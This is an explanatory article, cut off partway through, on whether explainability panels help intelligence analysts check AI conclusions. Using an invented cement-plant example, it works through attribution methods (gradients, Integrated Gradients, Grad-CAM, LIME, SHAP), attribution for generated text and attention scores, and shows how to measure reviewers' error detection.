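# Explainability panels for AI analysis: whether attribution maps and cross-source comparisons let analysts verify a model's conclusions

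## What an explainability panel shows and what verification requires

An explainability panel appears beside an AI system's conclusion in an interface and shows material meant to help a person check that conclusion. The material may come from the model itself, such as a heat map laid over an image or a bar chart ranking the inputs by importance, or from elsewhere, such as a second data source that bears on the same question. A conclusion is the model's claim about the world in one case, and it can be right or wrong. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept it, and an analyst is a professional reviewer.

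In an invented example, a cement plant has stood idle for a year, and an intelligence agency wants to know whether it has restarted. An AI system receives a new satellite image, a short table of measurements from that image (trucks in the yard, length of any smoke plume, area of roof free of snow, month) and three written reports that mention the plant. The system then displays "operating, 0.91" above a two-sentence summary of the reports.

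Beside this, the analyst sees a panel with four parts. The first is a heat map that colours the satellite image, most strongly over the chimney and the truck yard. The colour shows each area's attribution score, which measures how much that part of the input contributed to the model's output under a stated method. A display of such scores over an image, text or table is called an attribution map. The second part is a set of feature-importance bars, which show the same kind of score for the table of measurements, with a long bar for trucks and a shorter one for the plume. The third part shades the text of the three reports by attention score, with the darkest shading on the phrase "resumed production". Attention scores are weights inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Each weight sets how much the network draws on one position in the text when computing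 its representation of another. The fourth part is a cross-source comparison, which sets the conclusion beside surface temperatures from another satellite's thermal sensor and a count of freight wagons leaving the plant's siding.

The heat map, bars and shading describe the model's computation. They may draw the analyst's attention to a plume she had missed, but otherwise she learns nothing new about the plant from them. The thermal and freight records describe the plant itself, though they may be inaccurate. Because the panel shows both kinds of material together, often in the same visual style, analysts can easily treat them as the same kind of evidence.

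### The models, the reviewers and the case for panels

The image and the table go to a classifier, a model that outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. Here the labels are "operating" and "idle", and the interface prints the one with the higher score. An analyst can read a score of 0.91 as a 91% chance of being right only if someone has checked that about 91 in 100 conclusions with scores near 0.91 are correct. The reports go to a language model, which outputs text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over what could come next. Those probabilities apply to the wording, so an analyst can't read any of them as the probability that the kilns are running.

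In imagery work, the reviewer is usually an analyst with a professional stake in the answer. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) is written by a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. Pierson writes that computer vision already does well at change detection, which flags departures from a known baseline across wide areas, as in the cement plant case, and at persistent monitoring of objects such as vehicles and vessels. Pierson reports that analysts learn to interpret images by hand and validate conclusions themselves, and that they are personally accountable for judgments that may influence military action. Yet there is little doctrine on what to do with a confidence score. Pierson thinks the resulting caution slows adoption, and wants machines to do the first pass by default while people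 handle interpretation and judgment. If agencies take that advice, analysts will more often see an image after a machine has analyzed it, and their ability to spot the machine's errors will matter more.

In May 2026 Chris Scolese, the outgoing director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the US spy satellites, called explainability "a major concern for us", according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'explainability' is a 'major concern' for National Reconnaissance Office* (2026). He said verification is "relatively easy" when AI helps design a satellite or operate one in orbit, because staff can run tests and double-check the outcome. Testing is much harder when AI fuses sensor data into an intelligence product, because the work often happens in real time, so he argued that the agency has to understand its algorithms. The basic case for panels is that when nobody can readily test an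 answer, analysts should inspect the process that produced it. Scolese spoke of the need to "look inside the black box of AI and verify the prediction". These are two different tasks, and the main dispute about panels is whether doing the first accomplishes the second.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives an intelligence analyst as one of the programme's motivating users. She receives algorithms' recommendations drawn from masses of data, many of them false alarms, and must decide which to report as supporting evidence and which to pursue further. The paper illustrates the technology of the day with a classifier that outputs "This is a cat" with a probability of 0.93. The programme wanted systems that would add reasons, such as fur, whiskers and claws.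 It also set out to measure several things separately, including whether users liked the explanation, could predict what the system would do, performed the task better and trusted the system appropriately.

### Four aims

Those measures correspond to different aims, and people who build or buy panels often run the aims together.

Understanding the model means knowing how it turns inputs into outputs. An analyst who knows that the plant classifier relies on truck counts, for example, can predict that it will label an abandoned plant "operating" if a haulage firm has rented the yard. But she could understand the model completely and still not know whether the cement plant is running this week.

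Auditing the model means examining its behaviour across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report for one patient, from systemic oversight, in which a designer watches for declining performance over many patients and eventually retrains the system. An auditor of the plant classifier might collect attribution maps for five hundred sites and discover that the model relies mostly on the month of the year when it classifies winter images. Month would then be a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't reliably linked to it in the world. This finding may justify withdrawing the model, but it doesn't establish whether this plant is operating, because a classifier that relies on a spurious cue can still be right about a particular site.

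*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude toward a system, from reliance, which is observable behavior. A reviewer may distrust a system and use it anyway because she has no alternative. Trust can also be justified without inspecting the model. Beisbart's entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the track record of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, justifies belief in its next prediction. The same reasoning would support some confidence in a plant classifier that has been right 80 times in 100. But a track record supports every new conclusion equally, so the analyst can't use it to tell which ones are wrong.

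Verification is finding out whether a particular conclusion is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines it similarly and argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow verification. For the cement plant, this means finding out whether the kilns ran. A site visit would show that, and electricity bills might. Analysts usually have to settle for weaker evidence, which can verify a conclusion only to some degree.

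To verify a conclusion even partly, an analyst needs access to something that looks different when the conclusion is wrong than when it is right. If the heat map would glow over the chimney whether or not the kilns were lit, the glow cannot help her tell whether they were. According to Gaube and colleagues, an informative cue has to be available in time, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. These conditions apply directly to a panel. Their examples of such cues include violations of domain-specific rules and discrepancies between a model's output and a valid external benchmark. A freight record with no departures would reveal such a discrepancy, provided that it appears on the screen, the analyst looks at it, and she knows whether this plant ships by rail.

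### Counting the errors that reviewers catch

The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that placing a person between the model and the decision does not by itself ensure better outcomes. To learn whether a reviewer helps, someone has to compare her decisions with the truth, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

The error detection rate is the share of wrong conclusions that the reviewer rejects. Over-reliance is accepting wrong conclusions because the system produced them. Under-reliance is rejecting correct ones.

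Suppose the plant system produces 100 conclusions about 100 sites, and 80 are right. A reviewer working without a panel accepts 70% of the right conclusions and 50% of the wrong ones. Then the agency installs a panel, and on a comparable batch she accepts 85% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. (These figures are made up to show the arithmetic.)

| | Without panel | With panel |
|---|---|---|
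| Right conclusions accepted, of 80 | 56 | 68 |
| Right conclusions rejected | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong conclusions accepted, of 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Wrong conclusions rejected | 10 | 7 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 66 | 75 |
| Error detection rate | 50% | 35% |

The panel improves overall accuracy, adding nine correct decisions in every hundred. But it fails as a way to catch errors, because the reviewer now accepts 13 wrong conclusions, up from 10.

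Accuracy hides this because it is a weighted average. If p is the share of the model's conclusions that are right, then

accuracy = p × (share of right conclusions accepted) + (1 − p) × (error detection rate).

With p at 0.8, a percentage point of extra acceptance among the right conclusions adds four times as many correct decisions as a point of error detection. In the example, the panel raised acceptance by 15 points for both right and wrong conclusions, which added 12 correct decisions and removed 3. If only 40 of the 100 conclusions had been right, the same change in behaviour would have lowered correct decisions from 58 to 55. The panel's apparent benefit therefore depends on how often the model is right. A reviewer who accepts everything unread catches no errors but makes 80 correct decisions, more than in either column of the table.

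With the panel, the agency wrongly rejects 12 fewer conclusions but misses 3 more errors, so the panel does net harm whenever a missed error is more than four times as harmful as a wrongly rejected conclusion. That threshold seems easy to reach when a false report may influence military action.

A better description of the reviewer's change separates her willingness to accept the AI's conclusions from her ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal-detection task, a framework from psychology that measures the two separately. In the example, the standard index of discrimination, where zero means guessing, rises a little, from 0.52 to 0.65. The index of bias toward accepting rises much more, from 0.26 to 0.71. Similarly, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision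 Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide a reviewer's losses into those from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and those from following it in the wrong cases. A panel meant for verification should reduce the second kind of loss.

The word "because" matters in the definition of over-reliance, since an analyst who would have judged the plant to be operating anyway has agreed with the system without relying on it. Guo and colleagues therefore define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the same difficulty and describes a common remedy, recording how often people change an initial answer to adopt the AI's. Without an initial answer, the 10 wrong conclusions accepted in the table are only an upper limit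 on over-reliance, since the analyst might have made some of those mistakes unaided.

Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible even when it errs, and calling that over-reliance seems unfair to the person. They would rather ask whether she followed whichever party could be expected to do better. This is a good objection to judging single decisions by outcome, but a weaker one to measuring rates over many cases. An agency that employs a reviewer to catch errors still needs to know how many she catches, and the accuracy of her final decisions does not show this. Accuracy is still the most widely used measure, even in research on appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies chosen because they measured appropriate reliance objectively; 16 reported decision accuracy,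 and 13 reported over-reliance separately.

The claim that a panel lets analysts verify a model's conclusions thus raises three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

1. Is the display true to the model? This is the question of faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. The heat map over the chimney may look convincing, which makes it plausible, even if the chimney had little effect on the score.
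2. If the display is true to the model, does that bear on whether the conclusion is right? The classifier may really have used the trucks in the yard, and the trucks may be there to haul away scrap.
3. Do people detect more wrong conclusions when they have the panel? Answering this takes a count of what reviewers accepted and rejected, with the right and the wrong conclusions kept in separate columns.

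## How feature-importance scores are computed and what they mean

Analysts can't judge whether a heat map accurately reflects the model unless they know what quantity its colours represent, and panels seldom include this information. Several common methods produce maps and bars that look alike but measure different things.

Every attribution method starts with a model, treated as a function f that takes an input x with d features (such as the pixels of a satellite image or the entries in a table of measurements) and outputs a score f(x). The method turns that score into d numbers, one for each feature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this leaves d unknowns with only one prediction to determine them, so infinitely many lists of numbers would fit.

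A method therefore needs additional conditions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between methods to five choices: what counts as the absence of a feature, which input serves as the comparison, what path connects that input to the one being explained, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to conserve when passing credit back through the network's layers. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they cite a proof that no method can meet all of a short list of reasonable requirements.

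### Gradients and baselines

The simplest method measures how steeply the score changes when one feature changes a little. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x + b, so each pixel's weight is its slope. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to deep networks, which are far from linear overall but roughly linear close to any one image. The slopes of that local approximation form the gradient, w = ∂f/∂x, which can be computed in a single backward pass through the network. A colour image has three slopes per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's brightness in the map.

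A pixel in such a map is bright if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, so a pixel that counts towards "operating" looks the same as one that counts against it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says these pixel-level maps tend to be noisy.

A more serious problem is that small changes are often the wrong ones to consider. Suppose the plant's score rises with the number of trucks up to ten, then levels off. With thirty trucks in the yard, adding or removing one doesn't change the score, so the gradient for trucks is zero and their bar has no length, even though removing all thirty would sharply lower the score. Researchers call this saturation.

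Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reduce the problem to one variable. Their function is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x accounts for everything the function has gained. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline: an input x′ that stands for the absence of evidence. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

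IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise developers to check the total of the scores against f(x) − f(x′).

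An Integrated Gradients score is thus a feature's share of the difference between the model's score for this input and its score for the baseline, so it depends on which baseline is used. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both splits are correct, but they make different comparisons. If the features were heat and trucks, the first split would compare the plant with one that has neither, and the second would compare it with one that is hot but has no trucks.

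The choice of baseline is harder to see with images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition because it contains no objects and the model's score for it is near zero. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline, so any pixel that matches the baseline scores zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a photograph of a killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the map. Likewise, a black coal heap at the cement plant would get no colour however much the classifier relied on it. In the article's example for tabular data, a blood sugar reading of 0 would be fatal to the patient, but blood sugar receives no importance if the baseline is also 0.

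The article tries several alternative baselines, and each has a flaw. A blurred copy of the image gives more importance to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise matches some pixels by chance and gives them no importance. The image furthest from the original in colour contains much information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly. Averaging over many baselines reduces these effects, but someone still has to choose what to sample from. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews methods that draw the baselines from the data or from specially constructed sets.

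The choice of baseline can change both an attribution map's benchmark grade and the signs of its scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs and graded the maps on a benchmark where higher is better. With the same model and photographs, the average grade was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. In tests on synthetic data, *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) found that scores were all positive with a baseline inside the range of the data and on the boundary between classes, but a mix of positive and negative with a baseline outside that range. An analyst could therefore see the same feature shown as evidence for a conclusion on one panel and against it on another that uses a different baseline.

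*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it specifies the question being asked, but warns against baselines that could never occur, such as an average state that the physical system never reaches. For example, the average of all the cement plants in a training set might have 12.4 trucks and a half-smoking chimney, which no real plant could have. For an analyst who wants to know whether a plant has restarted, the same plant in a month when it was certainly idle seems a better baseline, and the panel could display that choice beside the bars.

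### Regions instead of pixels

Many image heat maps come from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a method that works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image, layer after layer, and each filter produces a channel, a grid that records where in the image its pattern appeared. Early layers pick up edges and colours, and late ones tend to pick up parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the channels of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, in three steps.

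1. Compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every channel Aᵏ.
2. Average these gradients over the Z cells of each channel to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the channels using those weights, and set negative totals to zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The map shows where the network detected patterns that raise the score for the chosen class. Each map is calculated for one class, so an analyst can request a map for "idle" even when the model's conclusion is "operating". For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got maps that highlighted each animal separately, whereas pixel-level gradient maps for the two animals were nearly identical.

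The third step removes everything that counted against the class, which makes a conclusion harder to check. If snow on the kiln roof lowered the plant's score for "operating", the roof is blank on the map, just as it would be if the model had ignored it. The map is also coarser than it looks. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer had a grid of 14 by 14 cells. If the satellite image spans 700 metres, each cell covers 50 metres of ground, and a chimney can share a cell with the trucks parked beneath it. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which produces the smooth contours. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps then became much worse at separating one class from another.

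LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cut the input into pieces that a person would recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. They then create many altered copies, each with a random selection of pieces deleted or greyed out, and run the model on every copy. Finally they fit a linear model g to the results by minimising

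Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of pieces it keeps, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. The fit can use only a limited number of pieces, and their coefficients are the scores. A patch's score therefore estimates how much its presence adds to the model's output, averaged over altered versions of this image, with the most weight on those closest to the original.

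That average depends on how the software divides the image, what it puts in place of a deleted patch, and how fast the weight shrinks. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of present and absent patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". A plant classifier that responded to the low winter light across a whole image would pose the same problem. Greying out patches raises a further problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues describe for any method that alters images. A score may drop only because the training data contained no such pictures.

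The copies are random, so two runs on the same image can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. An analyst can check whether the ranking holds by running the method several times. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest showing how well the linear model fits, since a poor fit would warn her that no simple set of bars can describe the model near this input.

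### Shapley values and what the bars leave out

The bars beside the plant's table of measurements would most likely come from SHAP. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that LIME and several other methods all explain a model's output as a starting value plus one number for every feature present. They then required that the starting value and the numbers add up to the output, that a missing feature get zero, and that a feature's number not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the other features. Only Shapley values meet all three conditions. Game theorists have used them since 1953 to divide joint earnings among the members of a team.

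To calculate it, imagine the features arriving one at a time in random order. Each is credited with the change in the score at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. Writing v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

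A reduced version of the plant classifier uses two pieces of evidence: heat, which the table records as the area of roof free of snow, and trucks in the yard. The figures are invented. The score is 0.1 with no evidence, 0.3 with heat alone, 0.2 with trucks alone, and 0.9 with both. Heat adds 0.2 if it is included first and 0.7 if it is included second, for an average of 0.45. Trucks add 0.1 or 0.6, for an average of 0.35. The two bars show these averages, which sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

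Now compare two other models that give this plant the same score of 0.9.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heat alone | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Trucks alone | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bar for heat | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Bar for trucks | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Score after striking out the trucks | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.9 |

The bars are identical in all three columns. With two features, heat's Shapley value is half the total rise in score plus half the gap between the two solo scores. Any model that scores 0.1 with neither feature, 0.9 with both, and 0.1 higher with heat alone than with trucks alone will therefore produce these bars.

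Suppose the analyst learns that a haulage firm has rented the yard, so she removes the trucks from the evidence. Model A's score falls to 0.3, because its score is high only when both pieces of evidence are present. Model B's falls to 0.55, and model C's stays at 0.9, because heat alone was enough. If the system prints "operating" for scores above 0.5, only model A's output changes to "idle". The truck bar does not reliably show how much the score would drop without the trucks. Subtracting its 0.35 from 0.9 gives 0.55, which is correct only for model B, where the two effects simply add.

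So she cannot tell from the bars what would happen if a piece of evidence were false, which is what she needs to know when she has reason to doubt it. The software computed v(S) for these combinations, but then averaged the values to draw the bars. A panel that let her remove the trucks and rerun the model would show her the bottom row of the table.

The bottom row also depends on how the software fills in the missing truck count. The classifier can't run without one, so "heat alone" means heat plus some substitute count. Lundberg and Lee define the score with missing features as the model's expected output given the features that are present. For speed, they approximate this by treating the features as independent. The two calculations can give very different scores. With the approximation, the software uses truck counts from all sorts of sites, including idle ones, and averages the model's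 outputs. With the original definition, it uses only counts from sites whose roofs are about as warm as this one. Since warm roofs and busy yards usually go together, most of those counts will be high, and so will the score for heat alone.

Sarpong and Commey describe an unresolved dispute between advocates of the two versions. Advocates of the independence version say that the conditional one confuses association with cause. Under the conditional version, month could get a bar even if the classifier ignored it, because month predicts snow and snow affects the score. Critics of the independence version object that it runs the model on cases that never occur, such as a July image with snow on the roof, and bases the explanation on those outputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which they seldom are, and they want anyone who reports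 Shapley scores to name the version used. The independence version seems closer to the question of an analyst who suspects that a record is wrong, because an erroneous truck count could actually appear with any roof.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller input, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it limits the output along the whole path from the baseline, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems fair. In practice, the choice often depends on how much computation each method needs. An exact Shapley calculation needs a score for every subset of features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features,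 so software relies on sampling or shortcuts for images and long texts.

### Attribution for generated text

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, choosing each after processing the prompt and everything it has written so far. The summary therefore has no single score to divide up, but each choice works like a small classification, so any of the methods above can explain it. Sundararajan and colleagues did this early on with a translation system. In the German output for "good morning ladies and gentlemen", most of the credit for "morgen" went to "morning", and most of the credit for "und" to "and".

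A two-sentence summary of the reports on the cement plant might have forty tokens, each with its own map. A common way to condense the maps is to add up only the scores that fall on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this omits any influence that passes through earlier output. In an invented example, the first sentence of the summary gets 0.8 of its credit from report A and 0.2 from report B. The second sentence, "The plant is therefore operating", gets 0.9 from the first sentence and 0.1 from report C. If the software discards the link between the sentences, report C appears to be the only source for the conclusion.

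Their method, CAGE, keeps the links. It scores every token (or sentence, to save computing time) against all the earlier ones, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest so that each row sums to 1. This gives a table A of direct influences, which one can also draw as a network of arrows running forward in time. The method then adds up the influence along every chain of arrows:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

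where I is the identity matrix. The first term counts direct links, the second counts chains of two links, and so on, until the chains run out of earlier text. For the second sentence about the plant, report A now gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, report B gets 0.18 and report C keeps its 0.10.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four small language models with five underlying attribution methods. In one test, the models solved arithmetic word problems to which the researchers had added irrelevant sentences. The researchers measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE beat simple addition in 17 of 20 comparisons and raised this fraction by 40% on average, and by 134% in the best case. But the fraction with CAGE still ranged from only 0.15 to 0.64, so even the best combination of model and attribution method gave more than a third of the relevant sentences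 too much or too little credit. The test also assumes that the models used the sentences a person would need. CAGE won every test in a separate set, in which the researchers deleted high-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the original output became.

Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation. Two of its simplifications matter to an analyst. First, it sets negative scores to zero, which removes whatever made the output less likely. If report B described the kiln as cold, and this made the model less likely to write "operating", report B would vanish from the map for that word, though it may be the report she most needs to read. When Walker and Ewetz allowed negative values in the graph, the results got markedly worse. Second, every row sums to 1, so the map always assigns full credit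 to the text on the screen. A statement about the plant that the model had memorised in training would still appear to come from the three reports.

Scoring generated text also requires choosing what to score and how finely to divide the prompt. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, score the answer instead of its exact wording. Their tool removes user-defined segments of the prompt, requests ten responses from the model each time, and counts how many satisfy a rule, such as containing the word "no". It then computes Shapley values for the segments from those counts. In their example, GPT-4o mini is asked whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat, and correctly answers no, because the only dish is steak tartare. Dividing the prompt into sentences put the most weight on the two relevant ones. Dividing it into phrases such as "signature and only dish"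 singled out the deciding facts, and a measure of how well the scores predict the model's behaviour rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

Boyle and colleagues write that the user thereby confirmed that the model had followed the correct reasoning, but the scores show only that removing certain phrases changes the answer. One would expect the same result whether the model had reasoned from the menu to the customer's taste or had merely reacted to "raw meat" and "tartare" occurring in the same prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues were more careful about their own method, and wrote that they had not addressed how features interact or "the logic employed by the network". The choice of segments can mislead in the plant case too. If a report reads "officials denied that the plant had resumed production", a word-by-word map might colour "resumed production" strongly and "denied" faintly, and an analyst skimming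 the panel could misread the sentence as reporting a restart.

### What a high score leaves open

Even if the software has computed the truck bar correctly, using a method and baseline that the analyst knows and accepts, she can't conclude from the bar that there are trucks in the yard. The software calculates the bar from the number in the table, so the bar would be just as long if an earlier detection step had counted shipping containers as trucks.

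A long bar does not mean that the feature is good evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", a leftover from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The scores were useful for understanding the classifier, even though the word had no connection with either belief.

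The formulas above use the model, the input and some comparison input, but have no term for whether the plant is in fact operating. The bars for a mistaken 0.91 therefore add up just as well as those for a correct one. Sarpong and Commey describe a relative of SHAP, called SAGE, that does use the right answers. It measures how much each feature reduces a model's errors across a whole dataset, so someone must already know the true answer for every case to run it.

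## What attention scores record

The shading over the three reports takes little extra computation to produce, because a language model computes attention scores whenever it runs. An attention score is an intermediate number in the model's arithmetic. Unlike an attribution score, it isn't designed to measure how much each word contributed, and researchers have argued since 2019 over how closely it tracks that contribution.

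A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, units called attention heads move information between positions. Each head derives three vectors from every position: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head multiplies that position's query by the key of every position it can draw on, converts the products into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula, which covers all positions at once:

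Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. The softmax function raises e to the power of each scaled product and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. These weights are the attention scores that a panel displays.

Suppose the model is about to write "operating", and one attention head draws on three earlier tokens: the marker that begins every text, "resumed" and "denied". Real value vectors are long, but this invented example reduces each vector to a single number, which is positive if it makes "operating" more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

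| | Start marker | "resumed" | "denied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled product | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| e to that power | 20.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Attention score | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Value | 0.1 | 1 | −4 |
| Score × value | 0.07 | 0.24 | −0.36 |

The head's output is the sum of the bottom row, about −0.05, which counts slightly against "operating". "Denied" contributes the most, even though it receives the least attention. On the panel, "resumed" would be nearly three times as dark as "denied". The shading also wouldn't show that the two words have opposite effects, since attention scores are never negative.

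### Large weights with small effects

The start marker's large score is typical. In the averaged attention maps of *From Attention to Activation* (2024), the first token received 52% of all attention. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues reported almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 405B, a large language model. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector is usually short. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues measured five models and found that the sink's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

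A sink lets a head do almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector. The marker still matters indirectly, because the weight it receives reduces the weight on other tokens. When they removed it and changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's vectors than it did with the marker in place. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), however, points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output.

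A head with a large output may still have little effect on the answer, because the model adds that output to those of other heads and later layers can offset it. Kadem and Zheng describe experiments in which switching off some of the heads with the highest average attention barely changed performance, while some heads with low average attention proved critical.

Information also mixes between positions. After the first layer, the vector at "production" may already contain information from "denied", earlier in the same sentence. If a head in layer 20 attends to that position, the panel shades the word "production", though the head may be using the information from "denied".

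### What an interface has to choose

A panel shows one shade for each word, but the model has an attention weight for every head in every layer. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives an example with 32 layers of 36 heads, which makes 1,152 values for each pairing of an input region with a stretch of output. The panel's designer has to choose which layers and heads to use, which output words to trace back from, whether to average the weights or take the largest, and how to treat the start marker. If the start marker receives 80% of the attention and the software hides it and rescales the rest, a phrase with 5% appears on screen with 25%.

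These choices can change which parts of the source an attention display highlights. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of one player's shortest field goal. The model correctly answered 21 yards and listed the distances of all three of his field goals. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report. Two heads in other layers attended to seemingly unrelated passages, and the average over all heads gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. Any of these would have looked like a normal attention display.

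Some of the weights may not be available. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full grid of weights, so the software has to recompute them. Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model, has only 8 layers of standard attention. Its other 24 use linear attention, which takes less computation and has no softmax weights. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) measured attention in this model by loading a second copy of it, taking the last standard layer, averaging its heads, and tracing back from the last 50 tokens generated. Those choices are defensible, but a panel based on different ones could show something else.

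### The dispute over explanation

The argument began with older networks, most of which read a text word by word in both directions and then applied a single attention layer to the resulting vectors. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used "explanation" to mean an account of which input words were responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention scores gave such an account, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the scores should change the prediction.

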